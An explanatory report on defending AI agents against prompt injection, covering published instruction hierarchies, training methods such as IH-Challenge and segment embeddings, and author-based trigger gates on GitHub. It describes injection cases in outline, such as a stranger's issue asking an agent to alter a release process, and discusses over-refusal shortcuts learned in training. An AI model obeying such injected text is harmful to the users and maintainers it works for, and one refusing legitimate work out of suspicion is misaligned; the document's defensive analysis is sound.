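# Instruction hierarchies and author-based gating as defences against prompt injection in AI agents

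## Whose instructions should an agent follow?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools. It might read files, run code, search the web or send an email, then use the result to choose the next step. The model itself only takes in text (sometimes images or audio) and produces text, including requests to use tools. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs its tools and enforces permissions. If the model requests a file, the harness opens it, adds its contents to the input and runs the model again. This cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished.

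The context window is the most text that a model can take in at one time, measured in tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Everything specific to the current task has to fit inside it, including the instructions from the company that built the product, the user's request, and the web page that the harness has just fetched. When a ChatGPT conversation outgrows the window, software shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts. The user may not notice, according to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document describing how OpenAI wants its models to behave.

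### One stream of text

The harness marks where each piece of text came from. In OpenAI's format, every message carries a role: "system" for OpenAI's own messages, "developer" for whoever built the application, "user" for the person using it, "assistant" for the model's earlier output, and "tool" for whatever a program returned. The application sets the role, and the model cannot change it. But before the model processes the messages, software converts them and their role labels into one sequence of tokens. An instruction from the developer and a sentence from a stranger's web page then pass through the same computation, and the model treats them differently only if training has taught it to.

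Older software can avoid a similar problem by separating commands from data. A programmer can send a database a command and a customer's name through separate channels, so the name cannot run as a command, whatever characters it contains. Language models have no such second channel. It's also not obvious where to draw the line between instructions and data, because people regularly expect models to take direction from data. A user pastes in an error message with no request attached and expects a fix. A project's documentation explains how to run the tests, and a coding agent would do its job poorly if it refused to follow those instructions.

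Prompt injection is the use of text to get an AI system to follow instructions that its operator or user did not authorise. In direct prompt injection, the attacker talks to the system, like the customer in one of the Model Spec's examples who tries to persuade a car dealer's sales bot to sell a car for a dollar. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives inside content that the agent reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a bug report. The attacker may never talk to the agent, and the victim is often a user who only asked for a summary.

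### Two published rankings

A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions an agent should follow. An instruction hierarchy is a ranking of sources that determines which instruction the agent follows when two conflict. Someone has to choose that ranking, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published one.

OpenAI calls its ranking the chain of command. The October 2025 text of the Model Spec has five levels of authority and a category below them for text that has none:

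| Level | Where the instruction comes from | What outranks it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only through the Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a system message | Root |
| Developer | The builder of the application, or a default in the Spec | Root, system |
| User | The end user, or a default in the Spec | Root, system, developer |
| Guideline | A weak default in the Spec | Everything above, even by implication |
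| No authority | Tool outputs, the model's own earlier messages, quoted or untrusted text | Not an instruction unless a higher level delegates authority to it |

Until September 2025, the level at the top of the table was called "platform" and had the same authority as system messages, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI then renamed it "root" and placed it above system messages, so that no message in any conversation, including one from OpenAI, could override a root rule. Guidelines are at the bottom of the table, and users can override them implicitly. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate voice lifts the guideline against swearing.

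In outline, the model applies the ranking by first gathering candidate instructions from the Spec itself and from any unquoted plain text in system, developer and user messages. Each candidate takes the authority of the message or section that contains it. The model then discards any candidate that conflicts with the letter or implied intent of a higher-level instruction, is superseded by a later message at the same level, or looks like a mistake, and it follows the rest. If a developer sets up a maths tutor to give only hints and a pupil tells it to forget its orders and solve the problem, the tutor should keep giving hints. OpenAI also says that lower-level text should not influence how the model interprets a higher-level rule, however urgent or clever the reasoning.

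Tool outputs have no authority by default, but a user can delegate some to them. "Follow the setup steps on our wiki" gives the wiki page some of the user's authority. In October 2025, OpenAI added that relevant tool outputs may sometimes carry implicit authority too, where this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. That is probably unavoidable, because an agent that needs explicit permission to rely on a README would be useless, but it makes the lowest row of the table less strict than it looks. In one of the Spec's examples, an attacker tampers with such a wiki page, adding directions to weaken the company's account security. The ranking alone doesn't settle this case, since the user did say to follow the page. OpenAI says the model should notice that the directions are out of character for an IT department and ask before acting.

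OpenAI replaced this text on 29 October 2026, announcing the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new edition groups its rules under five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, this means models must work out what users, developers and OpenAI intend, and go beyond literal compliance. The order of the parties is the same. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) summarises it this way: OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within what both allow. The blogger thezvi compared the editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged".

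Two of the changes that thezvi lists affect agents. Manipulation by third parties is now its own risk category. The older text mentioned malicious instructions on websites only as one way a model could end up with the wrong goal. The rule about controlling side effects also moved down from root to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it.

Anthropic's ranking for its Claude models is looser. It names three principals: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its programming interface, and the end users. They correspond roughly to OpenAI's system, developer and user levels, and are trusted in roughly that order. However, users keep some protections that no operator can remove, and an operator who asks for something clearly harmful loses some trust. Documents, search results and tool outputs are not principals. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude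 should treat their presence as information and decide what to do based on what its principals want.

The looseness is deliberate. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the model's intended character and priorities, aims for Claude to understand its situation well enough to construct any rules Anthropic might have written, and to act well where such rules would fail. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues instead for a public set of rules, because intelligence alone does not determine how to trade one value against another, and because public rules let outsiders tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. thezvi thinks the October revision widened this contrast between rules of action and an emphasis on character.

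The disagreement makes only a limited difference to prompt injection. Both companies give a stranger's web page less authority than any principal, and both rely on the model's judgement when a principal has directed it to a page that turns out to be hostile. The approaches differ mainly in what an attacker can try. Persuasive text has little effect on a strict rule, but the rule can give the wrong result when somebody mislabels the text's source. A model using its judgement can catch the mislabelling, but an attacker can also try to persuade it.

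Neither document is evidence of how models behave. OpenAI writes the Spec as a target, usually zero to three months ahead of its current models. OpenAI says production models fall short of the Spec because training lags behind the text and cannot cover every situation, and because a model can learn the right outputs for the wrong reasons and then behave wrongly in new situations.

### A repository with five parties

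Suppose a software project keeps its code, and the discussions about it, in a public online repository. The maintainer runs the project and decides which changes go in. A contractor whom the maintainer is paying for a few months' work cannot alter the code directly, and instead submits pull requests, which are proposed changes that the maintainer can merge or reject. Because the repository is public, a stranger with a week-old account can file an issue (a bug report or a request) and comment on other people's. A dependency-update bot opens a pull request whenever an outside library the project uses has a new version, and copies the library's release notes into the description. An agent that can edit the code starts work when somebody mentions it in a comment, and reads the discussion to find out what to do.

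Suppose the stranger files an issue. Most of it describes a real bug, but in one sentence the stranger asks any AI agent reading it to make an unrelated change to how the project publishes its releases. People who discuss how to handle this often treat three separate decisions as one.

A trigger gate is a check outside the model that controls who may start the agent. It can keep the agent from running when a stranger mentions it in a comment.

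*What may the agent read?* The next day the maintainer asks the agent to fix the bug. The gate correctly lets the request through, and the agent fetches the issue. The stranger's text then reaches the model unless a context filter blocks it.

If the stranger's text does reach the model, it sits in the same context window as the maintainer's request, and the model needs an instruction hierarchy to decide which to follow when they conflict.

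Getting one of these right does little for the others. Even with a perfect gate, the maintainer's own request can bring the stranger's sentence into the model's input. A model that followed the instruction hierarchy perfectly would ignore that sentence, but without a gate the stranger could still start the agent at the maintainer's expense. A filter that removed everything strangers write would stop the injection, but it would also hide the bug report that the maintainer ran the agent to deal with.

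The example also shows a gap in the published rankings. They rank roles in a product but don't assign those roles to the accounts in a repository. The maintainer is presumably a user, but the contractor's role depends on what the two of them have agreed, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can know. The harness therefore needs another source for the contractor's role. One common device is the author tier, a trust class that the harness assigns to the account behind a message. The bot is harder to classify, because the maintainer installed it and trusts it, but much of the text in its pull requests comes from people the maintainer doesn't know.

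A worse problem can arise when a harness assigns roles. OpenAI defines the user role as input from end users or a catch-all for data that the developer wants to give the model. If a hasty developer puts the whole issue thread into user messages as plain text, one message per comment, every comment gets user-level authority. Within a level, later instructions supersede earlier ones, so if the stranger commented last, a model that strictly applied the chain of command would favour the stranger over the maintainer. OpenAI lets developers mark text as untrusted, and says the model should ask for confirmation before any action with serious consequences when the origin of an instruction is unclear. The ranking still depends on the harness labelling text correctly.

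Gates and filters can fail. For example, a trigger gate may need to check with the hosting service whether the person commenting has permission to change the code, and the service may not respond. The gate can then fail closed, which means it doesn't start the agent, or fail open, which means it starts the agent anyway. The same choice comes up when a setting is missing. An empty allowlist (the explicit list of accounts, groups or programs that may pass) can mean "no one" or "everyone", depending on how the programmer wrote the check. Failing closed may leave the contractor's legitimate request unanswered for a day without anyone knowing why, while failing open gives an attacker a reason to make the check fail. The Model Spec sets a roughly similar default for the model itself, which is to do nothing when two root-level principles conflict.

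Four approaches to protecting such an agent have serious backers, some of whom support more than one. OpenAI is the best-known proponent of training the model to rank instructions by source, so that it can read the stranger's sentence without obeying it. Anthropic's Claude Code agent, when run on the code-hosting site GitHub, by default can be started only by people with permission to change the code. GitHub's own Agentic Workflows can also withhold content by low-trust authors from the model. Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, among others, assume that hostile text will sometimes get through and sway the model, so they rely on limiting what the agent can then do.

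## Training the model to rank instructions by source

Checking who wrote a message doesn't establish whether following it would help. In the repository example, the stranger's issue contains both a real bug report and an unrelated request about releases, so a gate or filter that checks only the author has to let both through or block both. Separating them requires reading the issue and comparing each request with what the maintainer wanted.

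The main argument for putting the defence in the model is that the model already has the maintainer's request and the issue in its input, and has to interpret both to do the job. If it can distinguish an instruction that helps carry out the request from one that conflicts with it, it can follow the helpful one and ignore the other, so good bug reports don't have to be rejected. A separate model could make the comparison, but it would need the same ability.

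Ranking instructions by source can also help against attacks other than prompt injection. When a user tries to extract a developer's confidential instructions or talk the model out of a safety policy, someone with less authority is again trying to override someone with more. A model that has learned the general rule might resist all of these attacks without a separate defence for each. But the protection depends on what the model learned in training, so it isn't guaranteed.

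### Aligned and misaligned instructions

The approach began at OpenAI with *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full control. Operating systems deal with that problem by giving programs different privileges, and the researchers wanted to do the same for instructions. They ranked system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own earlier outputs, and tool outputs last. In this scheme, the application's developer wrote the system message. OpenAI later added a separate developer role.

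The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is aligned, meaning that it has the same constraints, rules or goals as the higher-ranked ones. A misaligned instruction either opposes the higher-ranked ones or is unrelated to them. For example, if a car dealer sets up a bot to sell cars, a customer who asks it to speak Spanish is giving an aligned instruction. A request to become a gardening helper is misaligned, and so is a request to explain the Navier–Stokes equation, even if the dealer never prohibited physics questions. The model should ignore misaligned instructions and continue its task if it can, and refuse only if it can't.

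Wallace and colleagues trained the model to follow aligned instructions using a method they call context synthesis. A language model writes a compound request, such as a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and breaks it into "write a poem", "use Spanish" and "use 20 lines". The researchers place these pieces in messages of different rank, then train the model to give the answer it would have given with the whole request in the system message.

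For misaligned instructions they did the opposite and trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the low-ranked instruction, which they call context ignorance. Suppose a system message forbids legal advice and a user message tries to trick the model into giving some. The model is then trained to give an answer that ignores the trick, or one that a separate check has found to obey the rule. If the user's whole message is an order to become an AI without rules, ignoring it leaves nothing to answer, so the model is trained to refuse.

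In some tasks, no instruction in the input text counts as aligned. If a developer asks only for a translation, the model should translate every sentence in the text, including any phrased as an order. To produce target answers for these tasks, the researchers gave a model an extra warning to treat embedded instructions as data and discarded the cases where the injection still worked. They then trained on the remaining answers with the warning removed from the prompts.

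The researchers trained the model against indirect injection in a similar way. They took examples of a model answering questions from search results and used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to plant misleading instructions in those results. They then trained the defending model to give the original answer. They assumed that every instruction found while browsing or using a tool was misaligned, and acknowledged this as something to refine. One of their own examples of an aligned instruction is a website's invitation to click for a basketball score. The main attraction of the approach is that the model learns to judge whether an instruction is aligned. Because of this assumption, the 2024 training instead taught it a blanket rule for tool outputs, which is where indirect injection happens.

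The researchers applied this training to GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared the result with a version fine-tuned only on general capability data. Robustness improved on every main test, and resistance to system message extraction rose by 63%. They deliberately left some attacks out of the training data, including jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety training) and injections through tools other than the browser. Robustness to these attacks still rose by up to 34%. Describing the ranking in the system message worked far less well than training.

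The trained model followed harmless low-ranked instructions almost as often as the baseline on most tests, but refused more often on two. One consisted of innocent questions about the system message, such as whether the model had a browser, and the other of permissible requests worded like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues designed both tests around cases where over-refusal was most likely, and didn't expect a noticeable effect in ordinary use.

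These results are dated. GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, and the researchers thought their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks. But the distinction between aligned and misaligned instructions lasted, as did the idea of training on artificial conflicts between messages of different rank.

### Marking the source of every token

Role tags are special tokens at the start and end of each message that mark where the text came from. Delimiters similarly use a few tokens to mark, for example, where the instructions stop and the data begins. The model first converts every token into a long list of numbers called an embedding, and the word "delete" gets the same embedding whether the maintainer or the stranger typed it. The model therefore has to infer who wrote the word from a marker that may be thousands of tokens away.

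Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, see two weaknesses in this. The signal probably fades over long inputs, and an attacker who learns what the markers look like can try to exploit them. Their alternative, ISE for short, attaches the source to every token. It adds a small table to the network with one learned row for each type of source, by default four: system, user, data and the model's own output. The embedding of the token at position $m$ becomes

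$$e_m = E^{\text{Tok}}[x_m] + E^{\text{Seg}}[h_m]$$

where $x_m$ is the token and $h_m$ is the number of its source. The rest of the network runs as before. The surrounding software supplies $h_m$ separately from the text, so a stranger who types a convincing imitation of a system message still produces tokens with the data label. (The harness still has to assign the right label.)

The label doesn't tell the model what to do. It learns that from fine-tuning, and Wu and colleagues tested ISE with and without examples of attacks in the training data. In one set of experiments, on Llama-2-13B, injected text in the data tried to make the model print a particular word. The scores are the average percentage of cases in which the model didn't print it:

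| Training data | Attacks | Text labels | Delimiters | ISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | Familiar positions | 50.8 | 50.6 | 66.4 |
| No attacks | New positions | 47.1 | 50.7 | 61.1 |
| With attacks | Familiar positions | 92.3 | 99.2 | 99.8 |
| With attacks | New positions | 80.5 | 82.9 | 90.3 |

ISE helped most when the training data contained no attacks. The hardest attack inserted a fake answer to the original request, so that a new task seemed to follow naturally. Without attacks in training, the delimiter model resisted this attack 7% of the time and the ISE model 40%. When training included attacks, both models resisted it every time, as long as the injected text appeared in the same position as in training.

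Wu and colleagues also tried to rebuild the 2024 training data, which OpenAI couldn't share with them. On Llama-3-8B trained on their reconstruction, ISE raised average resistance to indirect injection from 77.5% to 82.6% when the injections were in familiar positions, and from 59.3% to 67.2% when they were in new ones. Compliance with harmless requests fell slightly with two of their three training sets and rose by about 10% with the third.

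ISE did less well in later tests. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, trained several open models without any attack examples. On two tests of indirect injection, ISE did no better on average than delimiters plus a written explanation, and on two others it did only one or two percentage points better. Their method rotates the embeddings of data tokens by a fixed amount instead of adding a learned row. It cut the average attack success rate on one of these tests from 45.6% to 28.1%. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, suspected that a signal added only at the input gets lost deeper in the network, so they added one at every layer. They report that attacks using the model's gradients to search for effective wording had success rates between 1.6 and 9.2 times lower than with earlier methods.

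Long conversations seem to be a bigger problem. Wu and colleagues trained only on single exchanges. In *IHDec*, Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested ISE on Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 26.8% on single-exchange conflicts, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model, but in conversations with several exchanges it scored 12.6%, compared with 31.2%. All three groups were promoting their own methods, so there is reason for some caution about how they ran the competing ones. Still, a label alone is unlikely to be enough, since a model also has to learn from its training data what the label implies in a long conversation. All the experiments used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, and it isn't clear how much would carry over to the largest models.

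### IH-Challenge

OpenAI returned to the training data in March 2026 with *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), which describes a public dataset for teaching the ranking by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model produces many responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), lists three ways the scoring can reward the wrong thing.

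A model can rank the instructions correctly and still fail a task because the task is too complicated. Another language model usually judges the responses, and it can make mistakes. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a system message asked for a sentiment label in lower case and a lower-ranked message asked for a capital letter. The model correctly answered in lower case, but the judge scored the attack as successful. The model being trained may also find a shortcut, the most familiar being to refuse anything that looks suspicious. If every training task that mentions a password is an attempt to steal it, the model can get full marks by refusing whenever a password comes up, but it will then refuse legitimate questions about passwords too.

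IH-Challenge uses tasks that are easy apart from the conflict between instructions. Each has a high-ranked instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranked message, and a short Python program that scores the response. For example, a system message may forbid the model from printing phone numbers or email addresses, even public ones, and the program checks whether the response contains any. Because the program checks only whether the response follows the high-ranked instruction, the score remains valid whatever an attacker puts in the slot. A language model drafted the tasks, along with sample responses that should pass or fail. The researchers kept only tasks whose programs sorted the samples correctly, then reviewed those tasks by hand.

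There are four families of task:

- Single-constraint tasks have one rule, such as including the word "kiwi" or answering only in valid JSON, a structured data format.
- Multi-constraint tasks combine two to six of those rules.
- Input-conditioned tasks make the model process the low-ranked message without obeying it, for instance by finding the last city it names and printing that in a fixed format.
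- Anti-overrefusal tasks contain a harmless request that an attacker has reworded to look forbidden. The model may be guarding a secret PIN when a user asks for a dummy PIN for testing. Refusing counts as failure.

While the defending model is being trained, a second model without safety training writes messages to fill the slot. It tests each message against the current version of the defender and revises it until it stops or runs out of tries. The attacker never changes, but its attacks get harder because it revises them against a defender that keeps improving. The researchers also included some ordinary tasks in the training, such as writing and tool use, to limit damage to the defender's other abilities.

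They trained GPT-5-Mini this way and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R, an internal model. Higher is better in every row:

| Test | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 16 robustness tests | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Developer–user conflicts | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System–developer conflicts | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Prompt injection, OpenAI's internal set | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Prompt injection and other conflicts, CyberSecEval 2 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
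| Avoiding over-refusal, IH-Challenge tasks | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Avoiding over-refusal, TensorTrust tasks | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The most striking gain was on the internal set, where the score rose from 0.44 to 1.00 without any change to the system message. The set includes attempts to make an agent send malicious emails, similar to attacks that OpenAI had demonstrated on its Atlas browser. The set is fixed, so a perfect score doesn't measure how the model would do against an attacker who adapts to it. The gain was small on the public CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, where GPT-5-Mini was already fairly good. Attacks through tools remained the harder case for a later model, GPT-5.6, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

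It's a little surprising that training on word games about PINs and JSON helps a model handle tool outputs. In all four sample tasks that Guo and colleagues print in full, the attacker's text goes into a user message, so at least some of the improvement probably comes from the model applying a general rule to tool outputs. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) provides independent evidence that this can happen, and that the effect can be modest. After similar training with no tool messages in the data, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an open model, on conflicts involving tools rose from 33% to 39%.

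The over-refusal score rose to 1.00 on tasks much like the training tasks but barely changed on TensorTrust, which comes from an online game of attack and defence. Together, these results suggest that training made the model more robust without making it refuse more. That is still a real achievement, since selecting a model on security scores alone would have led to a worse one. Leaving out the anti-overrefusal family raised average robustness from 0.941 to 0.957, but lowered the over-refusal score from 0.950 to 0.831 and helpfulness on safety-related conversations from 0.773 to 0.613.

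After training, the model had a lower win rate and preference score in ordinary chat. Guo and colleagues acknowledge slight regressions on both, whereas OpenAI's announcement lists the results under the heading "No capability regressions". Scores on hard science and mathematics questions stayed about the same.

The researchers also tested the models against attackers who could adapt. They paid 127 people to try to break the models, with bounties for success. The testers succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks against GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against GPT-5-Mini-R, despite making more attempts per task against the latter. When a second copy of the trained model checked its responses, the success rate fell to 7.1%. An attacker model trained against a frozen GPT-5-Mini-R did poorly at first but steadily improved. The training therefore makes successful attacks considerably rarer and harder to find, but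 a persistent attacker still finds some.

### The two instructions in the stranger's issue

Suppose the maintainer asks the agent to fix the bug the stranger reported, and the model receives the issue as a tool output. Besides making the request about releases, the stranger wrote in the issue that running an existing test on an empty file reproduces the crash.

A correctly trained model checks the stranger's suggestion to run the test against the maintainer's request. Reproducing a bug is a normal part of fixing it, the test is already in the project, and running it does no lasting harm. The suggestion is therefore aligned with the request, and the model runs the test. The stranger gains no authority, because the model is using the suggestion only as useful information about how to do what the maintainer asked.

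The request about releases has nothing to do with the bug, so the model leaves the release process alone, and the patch should be the same as if the sentence had never been there. Refusing the whole job would be a mistake, since it would let the stranger stop the maintainer's work with one sentence. Warning the maintainer would probably be good too, though training a model to act as if it never saw an instruction doesn't obviously teach it to report one.

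The 2024 recipe treated every instruction in a tool output as misaligned. A model that learned it perfectly would correctly ignore the request about releases, but it might also wrongly ignore the advice about the test.

The formal rule behind IH-Challenge has a different problem. Guo and colleagues start with all possible responses and go down the ranking from system to tool. Each role's instructions narrow the set of acceptable responses, unless that would leave none, in which case the model drops them:

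$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if this is not empty} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\mathcal{C}_i$ is the set of responses that role $i$ accepts, and $\mathcal{B}_i$ is what remains. The formula works well for a rule like "never print an email address". But an agent can fix the bug and also change the release process without contradiction. Taken literally, the formula would therefore allow the stranger's extra task, unless we read the maintainer's request as "fix this bug and do nothing unrelated". Wallace and colleagues' definition handles this case better because it counts unrelated instructions as misaligned. GPT-5-Mini-R's injection scores suggest that the model learned something more sensible than the formula.

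*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goals, which specify what to accomplish, from constraints, which restrict how. IH-Challenge and a similar NVIDIA dataset, HieraSuite, contain conflicts between two constraints and between a constraint and a goal, but by the paper's analysis neither contains a conflict between two goals. An instruction injected by a stranger is usually much closer to a rival goal than to a constraint such as a formatting rule.

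To fill the gap, Chen and colleagues generated 9,544 artificial examples in which each of two instructions is to process the other. In one, the system message says to wrap the user's message in tags, while the user's message says to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The correct response wraps the user's message in tags without carrying it out. The researchers measured performance with conflicting instructions as a percentage of performance without them, averaged over four existing benchmarks. Training on the examples raised this figure by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B. Average scores on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points. The researchers didn't test against attackers who adapt to the trained models, and didn't combine their examples with IH-Challenge itself, so it is unclear how much OpenAI's models would gain.

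One of their test cases resembles the repository example. A user asks for an analysis of a repository whose README contains an instruction to run an installation command. Before training, the Qwen model tried to run the installer. After training, it summarised the repository and asked whether to run the installer.

Asking seems right, because this instruction is neither clearly helpful nor clearly hostile. The same would be true if the stranger had said that reproducing the bug required installing a particular package. Fixing bugs often involves installing packages, but a package can also put hostile code on the maintainer's machine. An attacker who knows that the model follows aligned instructions has good reason to make a hostile instruction look aligned. A harness could help by telling the model that the author is a stranger and not the contractor, but that adds ranks to the hierarchy,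 and *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that accuracy fell in every model tested as the number of ranks grew.

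## Letting only trusted authors start the agent

With a trigger gate, the harness checks a message's author in ordinary code and never calls the model if the author isn't trusted. This means the harness doesn't have to tell the model that a message came from a stranger and rely on it to use that information well.

The main advantage of a gate is that attackers can't get past it by rewording a message. Even after OpenAI's IH-Challenge training, persistent attackers could sometimes get through to the model by rewriting a message repeatedly. A gate only checks whether the author's account is on a list, so a stranger's thousandth comment fails to start the agent just as the first did, however good attackers' models become at writing persuasive text.

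Ordinary code is also much easier to test than a model. There are only a few kinds of account, so a maintainer can check that the gate handles each one correctly, whereas nobody can test a model on every text it might read. Because the gate runs before the agent starts, a message that fails the check uses no tokens and never reaches the agent's tools or credentials.

One drawback is the loss of the bug reports already mentioned. A gate also depends on the harness identifying the author correctly, which is harder than one might expect.

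### From event to decision

A typical gate works in five steps:

1. The harness receives an event from the service where the conversation takes place. The event might be a new comment, a new issue or a chat message, and it includes the account that caused it.
2. The harness authenticates the account. Usually the service has already done this by making the user log in, and the harness relies on the account identifier attached to the event. It can't rely on the text, since a comment signed "the maintainer" may come from the stranger's account.
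3. The harness looks up the account's author tier. The tier may be in a list that the agent's owner keeps or in the event itself, or the harness may have to query the service for the account's current permissions.
4. The harness compares the tier with the threshold that the owner has set for this agent.
5. If the tier is high enough, the harness assembles the model's input and starts the agent. Otherwise it drops the event.

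Many gates also restrict the kind of event, and many have a list of named exceptions. With both included, the rule is

$$\text{start} \iff e \in E \ \text{ and } \ \big(t(a) \ge \theta \ \text{ or } \ a \in L\big)$$

where $e$ is the kind of event and $E$ is the set of kinds that the owner accepts. The account is $a$, its tier is $t(a)$, the threshold is $\theta$, and $L$ is the allowlist of exceptions. The content of the message appears nowhere in the rule. Many agents also wait for a keyword, such as a mention of their name, but anyone can type a keyword. It stops the agent from running when nobody wanted it, and does nothing to keep strangers out.

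### Association and permission

On GitHub, the event already contains a rough tier, called the author association. GitHub defines eight values:

| Association | Who has it | In the repository example |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The owner of the repository | The maintainer |
| Member | A member of the organisation that owns the repository | A colleague, if an organisation owned it |
| Collaborator | Someone with an invitation to collaborate on the repository | The contractor, if the maintainer sends one |
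| Contributor | Someone who has committed to the repository before | The contractor, after a first merged pull request |
| First-time contributor | Someone who has not committed to the repository before | The contractor, on a first pull request |
| First-timer | Someone who has not committed to anything on GitHub before | Possibly the stranger, on a first pull request |
| Mannequin | A placeholder for an unclaimed user | Nobody |
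| None | Someone with no association with the repository | The stranger, when filing the issue |

These definitions overlap, since a newcomer sending a first pull request seems to fit both "first-time contributor" and "none". The Zed code editor's developers suspect that a bug makes GitHub return "none" when it should return "first-time contributor". Their workaround, in *First-contribution autolabeler*, treats anyone without one of the other five associations as a newcomer. A gate that requires at least "collaborator" isn't affected, because it refuses newcomers with either association.

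The difference between association and permission matters more. An association records an account's relationship with the project, and a permission determines what the account can currently do to the repository. A large organisation may have hundreds of members who can read a given repository but can't change it, and it can invite an outside collaborator on the same terms. "Contributor" implies no permission at all, and the label covers both somebody who corrected one typo five years ago and a contractor who has written half the code.

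Association and permission are easy to confuse, partly because the event includes the author's association, while looking up their permission takes an extra query. OpenWrt, a project that makes software for routers, has a workflow that starts Claude when somebody types a command on a pull request. According to a note in OpenWrt's *Claude Code Review*, only users with write access can do this, but the code accepts any owner, member or collaborator. This may do no harm, because OpenWrt might give all of those people write access, and the workflow then runs a modified copy of Anthropic's software, which in its original form checks permission itself. But a maintainer who relied on the note would have the wrong idea of who could start the agent.

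### Four gates on GitHub

Many agents on GitHub run inside GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's automated jobs, called workflows, in response to events in the repository. In a public repository, strangers can trigger some of those events.

GitHub describes the access rules for Copilot cloud agent, its own coding agent, in its guide to the agent's risks. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* gives the rules for Claude Code Action, the software that runs Anthropic's agent inside a workflow. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a tool for writing agent workflows in plain English, has an optional author guard that GitHub explains in *Example: Automated Repository Maintenance*. GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* sets out actor and event rules for workflows with or without an agent.

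| Gate | What it checks | Who passes by default | What the owner can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | Write permission | Users with write access | Let automations respond to events from other users |
| Claude Code Action | Write permission, and whether the account is a bot | Human users with write access | List users without write access; list bots |
| Agentic Workflows author guard | Author association, separately for each kind of event | Everyone whose association is not on the skip list | The skip list |
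| GitHub's actor and event rules | User, role or app, and the kind of event | Every user with write access | Allow or exclude particular actors, events and workflow files |

**Copilot cloud agent.** Only users with write access can start the agent, and a context filter keeps other users' comments from it. Copilot can also run as an automation, on a schedule or in response to events. Automations ignore events from users without write access unless the owner opts in. GitHub warns that text from untrusted users can then become part of the prompt. It has the owner choose which tools the automation can use.

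The gate also establishes who is responsible for the work. GitHub lists the person who requested a change as co-author of Copilot's commits, and doesn't let anyone approve a pull request they asked Copilot for. The creator of an automation can't approve its pull requests either. Someone with write access therefore can't use the agent to get round a rule that a second person must review every change.

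Anthropic's Claude Code Action runs two checks before starting Claude, and the run fails if the account doesn't pass both. On issue and pull request events, the user must have write access, unless they are listed in the `allowed_non_write_users` setting. On every event, the account must belong to a human, unless the owner has listed it in `allowed_bots`.

Scheduled runs skip the write-access check because no user wrote the event, but they still go through the check for bots. GitHub attributes a scheduled run to a user, usually the last one to change the schedule. If a bot made that change, the daily report stops until the owner adds the bot to the list of allowed bots.

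The two checks matter most in what Anthropic calls automation mode, where the owner writes a prompt in advance and Claude runs without waiting for a mention. In that mode, nothing else stops an event from starting the agent. Developers can also lose the checks by using `claude-code-base-action`, a lower-level version that Anthropic publishes. It doesn't check the account's permissions, according to *Security*, a document in the action's official repository.

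**GitHub Agentic Workflows** left public preview on 28 October 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). A maintainer describes a job in a text file, and the tool compiles it into an ordinary Actions workflow. The author guard lets the maintainer list which author associations to skip for each kind of event. The compiler turns the list into a condition at the start of the job, so GitHub skips matching events before the agent runs.

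In GitHub's own example, the guard skips comments from owners, members and collaborators, so only outsiders' comments start the agent. This suits a workflow that moderates comments, because it has no need to spend money checking the maintainer's.

The same setting could exclude strangers, but a skip list is a weaker barrier than an allowlist because it lets through every association the maintainer didn't list. If a maintainer skipped "first-time contributor" and "first-timer" but forgot "none", the bug that Zed's developers suspect would let some newcomers in. If a maintainer left an association off an allowlist by mistake, the agent would refuse somebody it should accept, and that person would probably complain.

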